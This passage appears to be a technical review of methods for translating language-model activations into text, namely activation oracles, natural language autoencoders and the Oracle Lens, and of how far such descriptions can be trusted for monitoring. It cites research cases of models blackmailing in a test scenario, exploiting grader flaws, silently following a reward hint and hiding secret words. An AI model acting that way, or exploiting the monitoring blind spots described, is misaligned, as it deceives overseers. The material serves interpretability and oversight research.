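Progress since then has been modest. Karvonen, Luick and Nanda (2026) trained oracles on text that the target model had written itself, improved the conversational data, supplied activations from more layers and changed the insertion formula. They call the gains in capability "marginal", although the oracles became considerably more pleasant to use. If an oracle doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, distinguishes what an activation represents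 from what the oracle can put into words.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn mostly from questions with known answers, but researchers rarely know what a model was computing at a given token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for labels by testing whether a second model could rebuild the activation from its description alone.

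A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, therefore has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer under study. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. With h for the activation, z for the description and R for the reconstructor, training minimizes

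L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers scale all activations to length 1 and report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and h̄, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

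The reconstructor and the verbalizer need different training. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer samples discrete words, so the error can't pass back through the description into it, and it learns by reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions, and becomes more likely to write descriptions like them.

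A preparatory stage of training on summaries brings the FVE to around 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models studied. Even at 0.7, the typical error is about 55% of an activation's typical distance from the average (√0.3 ≈ 0.55), so a description can omit a good deal and still score well. Progress also slows during training, because each doubling of the number of steps raises the FVE by roughly the same amount.

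FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller models throughout training, yet did best on four of five tests with known answers. All three NLAs improved on these tests during training, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus NLA rose from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of its accuracy after the preparatory stage.

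### Why the descriptions need not be true or readable

The loss L compares two activations, so it does not directly measure whether the description is readable or true. A private code would work as well as English if the reconstructor learned to decode it, and so would a copy of the input text. A false statement can also earn reward. If an activation reflects a passage about medieval Korea, naming a king whom the passage never mentions may still help the reconstructor produce approximately the right activation.

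The first of these failures occurred in early experiments without the preparatory stage, when some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start from readable descriptions and penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from them. Writing quality still declined steadily during training. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information seems to be in the meaning. The verbalizer cannot copy the whole input when it is longer than the 500 or so tokens available for a description, although some descriptions quote sentences from it.

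The preparatory stage also explains the style of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They told Claude to concentrate on what such a model must be "thinking about" and to end with the role of the last token. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

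Claude saw only the text, not the activations. The finished verbalizer's short paragraphs, topic headings and statements about expectations come from Claude's descriptions. So when the verbalizer presents something as the model's expectation, that framing comes at least partly from Claude's guesses about how language models work. The researchers acknowledge that their request "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

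### One description checked against its prompt

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and obtained a description of the activation at the line break that follows. One paragraph of the description begins, "Informal, playful poetry collection format: The 'Foolish poetry!' header". The table paraphrases some of the description's claims.

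| Claim | Result of checking the prompt |
|---|---|
| The text is playful verse | True |
| Someone grabs a carrot | True |
| There is a header reading "Foolish poetry!" | False |
| Somebody asks for help fixing a poem | False |
| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | False, it is "it" |
| The verse is probably leading up to a rabbit | The prompt can't settle this |

The description's general theme is right, but several details are invented. This confabulation is common enough that the researchers advise reading for themes, especially ones that recur at neighbouring tokens. The last claim matters most to someone studying the model's reasoning, and it is the one a reader can't confirm from the prompt. The model did later write "rabbit", but a verbalizer could guess that from the carrot and the need for a rhyme with "grab it". The description also treats "rabbit" partly as a word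 already in the text and partly as one still to come, so a reader can't tell whether it refers to a plan.

### Editing a description to change the output

An NLA offers its own way to test such a claim, because the reconstructor turns text into activations. The researchers rewrote the rabbit description around a mouse, replacing "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

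h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

When the steering strength α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd text, such as a mouse "in a house of a cat". The evidence for a plan is also limited because the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the change may have only promoted that word.

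A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the activation at a single token in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and applied the resulting difference to the activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit named neither an odd number nor the word "odd", so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

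A stricter version of the mouse test replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. A description can therefore reflect a plan at a layer where changing the plan makes little difference to the output.

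### Oracle Lens: phrases with fixed directions

When the two parts of an NLA are trained together, the reconstructor can learn to use details that the verbalizer invents. The Oracle Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, prevents this by training the reconstructor first and then freezing it.

The reconstructor learns from the template lens, the method that derives a direction for a word from passages leading up to it. It maps any short phrase to a direction of this kind. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation:

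h ≈ c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c_K r_K, with every c ≥ 0

Here r₁ to r_K are the directions for the K phrases. Each phrase has its own weight, unlike the claims in an NLA description.

The Oracle Lens's ten phrases of four tokens each can be surprisingly specific. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, they included "blackmail him by revealing" at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off. In faulty code, they described a loop that deletes dictionary keys while iterating over them. At most tokens the phrases resemble upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries they often contain comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase referred to the model's own deletion. Text sampled from the model at these positions contained no such comments.

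On Claude Haiku 4.5, the Oracle Lens explained 31% of the variance after a correction for the directions in which activations vary most, so the figure isn't directly comparable with an NLA's FVE. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the Oracle Lens confabulates less than an NLA. It may also recover only the part of the activation that the model could put into words, whereas an NLA is meant to describe all of it. They haven't tested either idea.

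Open versions are weaker so far. *Oracle Lens*, a public release for Qwen 3.6 27B, produces a chosen number of phrases of a chosen length. *Oracle Lens (AO)*, another release for the same model, reports that reinforcement learning raised its FVE on new data from 0.120 to 0.155. Gong and colleagues tested a public version on their 2,400 prompts with an unstated concept of several tokens. It mentioned the concept in 2.2% of cases, compared with 2.8% for their Concept Lens with the R-lens and 1.1% with the J-lens. All three read the same activation, from a layer just before those where concepts become readable in Qwen. This accounts for the low rates and makes the comparison a weak test of all three.

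### Reading one model with another

An oracle or NLA normally reads activations from the model it was copied from, so a large model needs a large reader. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a way for a small model to read activations from other models. A trained adapter converts one activation from the model under study into a series of input vectors, which the reader processes as if they were tokens. In the first stage of training, the reader stays fixed while the adapter learns to produce vectors that make the reader reproduce the text up to the token the activation came from. In the second, the adapter and reader train together on about 950,000 questions and answers.

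The researchers compared methods on questions about a short text, with a single activation as the evidence. The score measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer and can be negative.

| Method, with each model reading itself | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| LatentQA | 0.327 | 0.370 |
| Activation oracle | 0.234 | 0.362 |
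| Patchscopes | −0.190 | −0.147 |
| SelfIE | −0.199 | −0.136 |

For this task, whether a method is trained matters far more than which trained method is used. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen read the larger Llama's activations, it scored 0.369, only slightly below Llama reading its own. Results were also similar when a reader trained on one model was frozen and only a new adapter was trained for another model.

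These questions concern what the input text contained, such as a person's profession. They therefore measure how much of the text an activation retains, not whether the reader can recover a step that the model worked out but never wrote. The reader can also learn part of the task from the questions alone. Without any activation, the fine-tuned reader improved substantially on classification but remained much weaker on facts and summaries.

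### What each reader sees and costs

| Reader | Activations per readout | Takes a question | Training, in processor-hours | Depth in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | One or many | Yes | 10 for an 8B model, 90 for a 70B model | Trained at 25%, 50% and 75%, tested mainly at 50% |
| NLA | One | No | About 576 for a 27B model, excluding the preparatory stage | One chosen layer, usually at two-thirds |
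| Universal Activation Verbalizer | One | Yes | About 14 per pass through the data, for a 4B reader in place of a 12B one | Best in middle to late layers |
| Oracle Lens | One | No | 2,000 to 4,000 for a 27B model, as Gong and colleagues estimate | One chosen layer |

The types of processor differ, so only the large gaps mean much.

An oracle that receives many activations has more information, but its answers can be less informative, because with an activation for every token it may be able to reconstruct the text and answer as any reader would. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used more single-activation examples in their classification training. An NLA receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions from the text.

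An investigator or monitor can ask a reader directly whether the model represents the situation as a test, but the question also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention is better evidence, because the reader had no cue to build on. In the question-answering readers they trained, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%. They built some of these readers from NLA verbalizers, which worked better than starting from the plain model. Pretraining a reader to reproduce the preceding text often worked just as well and took less compute.

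The methods differ as much in the compute they need to read activations as in the compute they need for training. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token coding task would take 5 million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer tasks, and they rule out reading every token during a model's training. The Oracle Lens takes about five seconds for one readout. An oracle can answer one question about many positions in a few words, which suits monitoring better if someone knows what to ask.

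Whether the important content appears can depend on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs at two depths of a model that researchers had deliberately taught to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The NLA just before the midpoint described these flaws as the reason for the model's habits. The NLA two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

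## Telling whether a description is read from the activation or guessed

Suppose a verbalizer receives the activation at "is" in the spider question and writes that the model has identified a spider and is about to answer "eight". The description is probably true. But a verbalizer is a capable language model, usually a copy of the one it describes, so it could recover the question from the activation, infer the spider, and write the same sentence even if the activation did not represent a spider.

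A verbalizer that fills in the reasoning from the prompt will describe what a normal model would have been thinking. This makes little difference when the model reasons in the obvious way, but it matters when the model answers "six" or acts on a motive it never writes down. A description guessed this way is a confabulation even when it is correct.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, borrow the term "privileged" from philosophy and cognitive science for the information a verbalizer ought to provide, which someone can get only by inspecting a model's internal states and not by reading the text or prompting the model. A description would convey privileged information if it revealed that the model skipped the "spider" step and used a memorized link from "webs" to "eight", but not if it only reported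 that the question concerns a web-spinning animal.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the boundary precise. An activation h depends only on the model's weights and the text T up to that position, and a description z depends only on h. For any fact Y that the text settles, it follows that

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A description therefore can't contain more about such a fact than the text does. It can add something only about what the weights make the model do with the text, such as a secret learned in training, a plan, or the real cause of an answer.

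### Answering the same questions without activations

The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the activations. Li and colleagues took questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They gave a model only the original text and the question, and compared it with two verbalizers from 2024, the untrained Patchscopes and one trained with LatentQA.

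| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The LatentQA reader never saw the text, but it could have answered the questions by recovering the text from the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. With activations from every token, this roughly matched the LatentQA reader on most of the question sets. The earlier benchmarks therefore test whether the input survives in the activations and can't show whether the target model added any knowledge of its own.

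To test whether descriptions were read from the activations or guessed, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people. In one version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes attached to their name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, and in a third they invented both the names and the attributes. The LatentQA reader named the person's favourite board game 42% of the time in the stereotyped version, 1% in the shuffled version and never in the invented one. With activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the reader's answers across the attributes matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the name.

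The activations did contain some of the missing information. On a version with at most ten options per attribute, a linear probe chose correctly 25% of the time, compared with 10% for chance, while both verbalizers scored zero. Training the LatentQA reader on the invented biographies did not help. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it picks from a short list while the verbalizers have to write the exact words. Activation oracles, a newer method, have also recovered a modest share of such facts. The criticism is decisive against the old benchmarks, but it does not settle how much a better reader could recover.

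### Recovering a secret that never appears in the text

The best way to show that an oracle reads the activation rather than guessing from the text is to use a task in which the text gives no clue to the answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses the secret-word test, in which twenty copies of a model are each fine-tuned to hide a different word. The oracle received activations from a prompt such as "Hint me". The prompts were the same for all twenty words, so a reader without activations could be right at most 5% of the time. Four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters were tested on 6,000 samples each, and their accuracy ranged from 22% to 43%.

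That is privileged information, since nothing in the text distinguishes the twenty copies. The result is evidence only that the information can be decoded, because the experiment did not test whether the target model uses the same representation when it writes a hint.

An oracle that is wrong more often than right is still useful if users can tell which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to assign a confidence to each answer. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

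| Method | Source of the confidence | Range over four oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Probability of each of the 20 candidate words, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement | Share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 0.67–0.91 |
| Fixed labels | Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.64–0.81 |
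| Self-report | A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 |

Forced choice also raised accuracy, to between 53% and 65%. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates. The oracle instead wrote generic words like "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the real word. Forced choice recovered the secret word in a third to a half of these cases, so the oracle often has more information than its answer contains. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence doesn't help. One oracle wrote "100" for almost every answer, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

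Forced choice needs a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown hidden objective doesn't have. Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement between samples in that case, but I expect it to work less well outside this game.

In the game, agreement among samples indicates that the oracle read the activation, because a guess from general knowledge is almost always wrong. On a task where the obvious guess is usually right, twenty samples could agree on that guess whether or not the oracle had read the activation.

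An oracle's silence can mislead too. The experiments in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used a similar game with five secret words and an 8-billion-parameter model, but trained some oracles on activations from the secret-keeping models themselves. Such an oracle ought to become a specialist. The opposite happened, most clearly with models that had trained only on the game and gave cooperative hints:

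| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

A probe could still find the secret word in the oracle's later layers, and removing the oracle's extra trained weights from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to report the word. The information therefore reached the oracle, but the oracle had learned to leave it out. This is plausibly because the word was present in every training example regardless of the question, so mentioning it never helped. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", while an oracle trained on the "moon" model tended to do the opposite.

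These results cover only one model and a few words, but they still favour training an oracle on a version of the model from before any suspicious fine-tuning.

### Why a good reconstruction does not make a description true

Natural language autoencoders have a check that oracles lack, because a second model has to rebuild the activation from the description. Denamganaï proves that no score based on this check can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ a rule that exchanges words, such as "rabbit" and "mouse", wherever they occur. Apply σ to every description, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

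(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

Every reconstruction and the score stay the same, but a person would now read about a mouse wherever the verbalizer used to write about a rabbit.

Real NLAs start from readable English, so such a complete swap is unlikely, but a milder version of the problem does occur. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that started from entirely implausible descriptions. After training, it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for a standard NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. According to Denamganaï's account of the study, a model acting as judge found 21% of the standard NLA's claims plausible before reinforcement learning and 7.6% afterwards. These rates depend on the judge and on a small open model, so they don't carry over to the NLAs for Claude.

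Denamganaï explains the gap with ideas from emergent communication, the study of how agents develop shared signals by playing games. In a generative game, a speaker describes a target and a listener rebuilds it. In a discriminative game, the listener picks the target out from similar alternatives. NLA training is a generative game, and it doesn't reward the details that distinguish a true account from a very similar false one. Monitoring depends on those details, which makes it a discriminative game.

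To measure this, Denamganaï took 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each account, with one or two claims changed. A judge model then read only the NLA's description and picked an account. The score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one. Since the wording of the accounts can give the answer away, Denamganaï also measured a floor, using a description from a different conversation, and reported

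gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the judge gained 0.052 of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. For Gemma, it gained 26%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained nearly 100% for both. Other methods of reading Gemma's activations did no better than the NLA. The judge gained 19% from an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% from the logit lens.

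The descriptions were much better at identifying the conversation. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the judge's score with Qwen's descriptions rose to 0.857. This fits the advice to read NLA descriptions for themes. It also means that matching a description to the right text is poor evidence that its details are correct. A reconstructor from a different NLA separated true from false accounts about as well when it read Qwen's descriptions, so a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the weakness.

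Changing the reward might reduce guessing. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a preliminary report, proposes an extra reward for factual accuracy, and Denamganaï suggests one for ruling out false accounts. Both rewards would need known facts to train on, and there are usually none about a model's unstated reasoning.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

Everything in those accounts was available from the conversation, so they can be checked without an activation. Denamganaï's other experiment tested a privileged fact, using the hints from Anthropic's 2025 study of written reasoning. The models answered multiple-choice questions immediately, with a hint in the prompt. In some cases the hint changed the answer, while in the control cases it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, and the only way to distinguish them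 is to run the model without the hint.

A reader could guess, without using the activation, that the hint caused the answer whenever the hinted option is wrong. Denamganaï therefore also scored subsets in which every hint was wrong.

A linear probe on the activations separated the two cases, scoring 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. Yet none of the 1,095 NLA descriptions mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%. An activation oracle and the logit lens did no better. The activations held relevant information, but the verbalizer omitted it and described the question's topic instead.

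Denamganaï read only one position, at a layer the oracle had not been trained on, and asked the oracle only to "Describe this text". A direct question about the hint might have worked better. The run without the hint establishes that the hint caused the answer, but not that the model uses the direction the probe found.

### Intermediate steps in competition problems

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether verbalizers can stand in for a chain of thought when the model writes none, which is the use that matters most for explanation. They gave open models about 900 competition problems, roughly 600 from US middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school contests, and required an immediate answer. An NLA then described the activation at the last position before the answer.

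Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description. They gave "Strict" to a description that revealed the item with no room for another reading, "Lax" to one that revealed it with reasonable confidence, and "Ambiguous" to one that a reader had to interpret generously. The other grades were for absent or misleading content.

| Criterion | What the description should reveal | Finding |
|---|---|---|
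| Output | The answer the model gave | Often mentioned, rarely singled out from other numbers |
| Method | How the model tried to solve the problem | Some hints, often among irrelevant methods |
| Values | The intermediate numbers | Some correct, often among unrelated ones |
| Coherence | Steps that lead to the output | Rare |
| Mistake | The error behind a wrong answer | 2 of 763 wrong answers graded Lax, none Strict |

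In one of the best cases, Gemma 3 27B had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. For the number of diagonals in an octagon, the description included the general formula and the answer, 20, but no intermediate values, so Gemma may have remembered the answer instead of calculating it.

Even the slope description could be a guess, because a verbalizer that recovers the problem and the answer can fill in the steps itself. Hu and Greenblatt could not rule this out. The reconstructions were no closer to the real activations than descriptions invented from the problem and the answer could reasonably produce. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, a single fixed vector came closer than the NLA's reconstruction on 29 of the 39 easy problems that the model had solved, although correcting one constant bias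 removed much of the NLA's disadvantage. If a description can omit the intermediate steps without making the reconstruction worse, a good reconstruction is not evidence that the verbalizer read those steps.

The descriptions usually garbled the problem and lost its numbers, and the verbalizer could not have computed 14/7 without the coordinates. This suggests that the value came from the activation rather than from the verbalizer's own calculation. But the verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down, in which case it could have computed the value itself.

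Wrong answers should show whether a description is read from the activation or guessed, since reasoning guessed from the problem alone will tend to lead to the right answer. But the descriptions explained almost nothing when the model's answer was wrong. This is partly due to the models. Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 3.3 70B solved 18%, so many wrong answers were probably guesses with no reasoning to find. A tentative probe also failed to predict the first token of Gemma's answer at the NLA's layer, which suggests that Gemma may not have computed an answer by that layer.

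An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B produced cleaner text but showed a clearer sign of confabulation. Given activations from the problem's own tokens, it wrote out a solution even where the target model had got the problem completely wrong. In other cases it fluently solved a different problem, sometimes one with the same final answer.

### Repetition, corroboration and steering

A user who has only one description of an activation can compare it with the descriptions at adjacent tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several adjacent tokens are more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence is an easy way to filter out stray details, but adjacent activations reflect almost the same text, so a verbalizer could infer the same false claim from each.

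Agreement with a method that doesn't share the verbalizer's biases is stronger evidence that a description is accurate. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, which could have prompted both the reply and the description. The researchers changed it to champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. They then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated foreign-language replies. These findings make the description more credible and suggest a cause in the training data, but they don't show whether the model's assumption about the user produced the reply.

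Text-only baselines and forced choice help establish where a description's information came from, but they don't test what the model uses either. Of the checks so far, only steering with an edited description changes something inside the model, and its results can mislead without controls.

In one of Hu and Greenblatt's best examples, Gemma was asked for the smallest positive n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, because 65 = 5 × 13 and 63 = 7 × 9. Gemma answered 561, which is the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. According to the description, the model was looking for the smallest composite number that is a pseudoprime. The researchers edited the description to say the smallest power of two with composite neighbours and steered Gemma with the difference, as in the rabbit-to-mouse edit, and Gemma then answered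 6.

On its own, this looks like a confirmed explanation of the mistake. Three controls weaken it:

- Edits taken from other problems also corrected Gemma's answer to this one about 17% of the time.
- Across 65 promising problems, a problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and an edit from a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10.
- Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake without the description. When the researchers asked Gemma to invent a description from the problem and the wrong answer, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10 attempts.

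Almost any change to its activations seems able to shift Gemma away from some wrong answers, so the correction is weak evidence that the description was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' edit from "reward" to "penalty" is still better evidence of causal relevance, because it had a larger effect than a random change.

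## How intermediate results are held and passed across token positions

Hu and Greenblatt looked for the reasoning behind answers to competition problems by reading one activation per problem, at the last position before the answer. If a model computes part of the solution at an earlier token and leaves it there, that activation may not contain it. Which positions are worth reading therefore depends on how models store intermediate results and move them between tokens.

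### Up through the layers and forward through the text

Computation in a transformer runs in two directions: up through the layers at each position, and forward to later positions through attention. Leaving out some rescaling, one attention head in layer ℓ writes this to position t:

head(ℓ, t) = Σ α(s, t) W h(ℓ, s), summed over positions s ≤ t

Here h(ℓ, s) is the residual stream at position s as it enters layer ℓ. The matrix W determines which part of the stream the head copies and in what form, and the weights α add up to 1.

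An attention head can read any earlier position directly, so the model doesn't need to carry a result through the tokens in between. If 500 words about something else followed "webs" in the spider question, the model could hold "spider" at the "webs" position and at none of the 500 words after it. But a head in layer ℓ reads only what the earlier position held at that layer. If the model identifies the spider at layer 30, a head at layer 20 can't read that result from a later position. Each move between positions also uses a layer, so spreading a calculation over many tokens doesn't raise the limit on sequential steps.

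Models can form judgements before they need them for a response. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the J-lens readout for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose, it included "safe". The readout for the version of the model without assistant training showed words like "pain" and "now" for both doses.

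Zou and colleagues traced how information stored at one token reaches a later one. In their test of whether a model can identify which of ten tokens they altered, the router heads attended mostly to the token immediately after the altered one. When the researchers redirected these heads to the token after a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. At the final position, activations for different altered tokens largely overlapped until a single layer (24 in Qwen, 17 in LLaMA, 29 in Gemma), where they separated into clusters. One layer earlier, it would have been much harder to tell from the final token which token had changed, though that information was already present elsewhere in the model.

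### How long a concept stays readable

The top J-lens token tends to persist across neighbouring positions only in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that its persistence was near the level for shuffled positions in early layers and fell back towards that level near the output. A monitor that reads only every few tokens should therefore miss less in the middle layers than in the last ones.

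The word lists used to measure the J-space's capacity also show that a change of subject clears concepts from the readout much faster than the passage of tokens does. Unrelated words soon dropped out, so only about six were present however long the list grew, while words from a shared category stayed. When the researchers switched to colours after eight animals, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, each category remained throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block's start.

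Information about the animals remains available to the model after it disappears from the readout, because the activations at the animal words don't change and later attention heads can still read them. A monitor that checks only the end of the list would detect colours, even though the model could retrieve an animal if the next question required one.

Concepts that are active at the same time may sit at different tokens. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while thinking about two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, both often appeared at the same token. When one was in the top ten at a token, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control that paired separate prompts. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the overlap was 9%, against 29% in the control.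 In one case, fruit appeared at "ook" in "crookedly" and the answer, seven, at "on", so reading either token alone would have missed one of the two.

### Attention heads that relay readable content

To find the heads that move J-space content between positions, Gurnee and colleagues examined each head's matrix W. They looked for heads that amplify J-lens vectors more than they amplify random directions and that keep each word's vector recognizable after copying. They ranked the heads in the middle layers on both criteria and selected the top 1%, most of which were in the first half of those layers. They then set these heads' outputs to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

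| Measure | No removal | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original top 25 J-lens tokens that remain, in the most affected middle layers | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept | 0.54 | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |
| Positions where the top next token changes | 0% | 5% | 2% |

The fall in reports is the most convincing result, because removing random heads didn't cause it. The researchers injected the concept while the model read the user's message, and the model reported it in its reply, so something had to carry it from the message to the reply. The loss of readout tokens is less specific, since removing random heads also eliminates 14% of them. Most next-token predictions stay the same because ordinary text seldom depends on this content. The relay heads are probably not the only route, as two thirds of the readout remains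 without them.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets offer a clean test of whether a model stores a result for later use. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation. A model that plans represents the rhyming word before it reaches the end of the line, and that representation affects the words leading up to it, whereas a model that improvises picks the word only when it gets there.

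Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" is the evidence for planning, because a swap that acted only on the last word would have left "coming" in place. But this is one example, and the vector for "light" might promote a related word like "morning" directly. The researchers also made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show which position held the plan.

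*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues tested in 2025 where Claude 3.5 Haiku holds a planned rhyme word, using the couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted one for "green", one position at a time. Only the intervention at the line break before the second line had any effect. Across 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

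Most open models seem to work differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The signal grew with model size and was clear in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced the activations at one position, across all layers, with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the generated line used that rhyme.

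| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In that model, patching the last word worked in early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Replacing what they carried changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. Patching only the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, so a search that tests heads one by one would have missed them.

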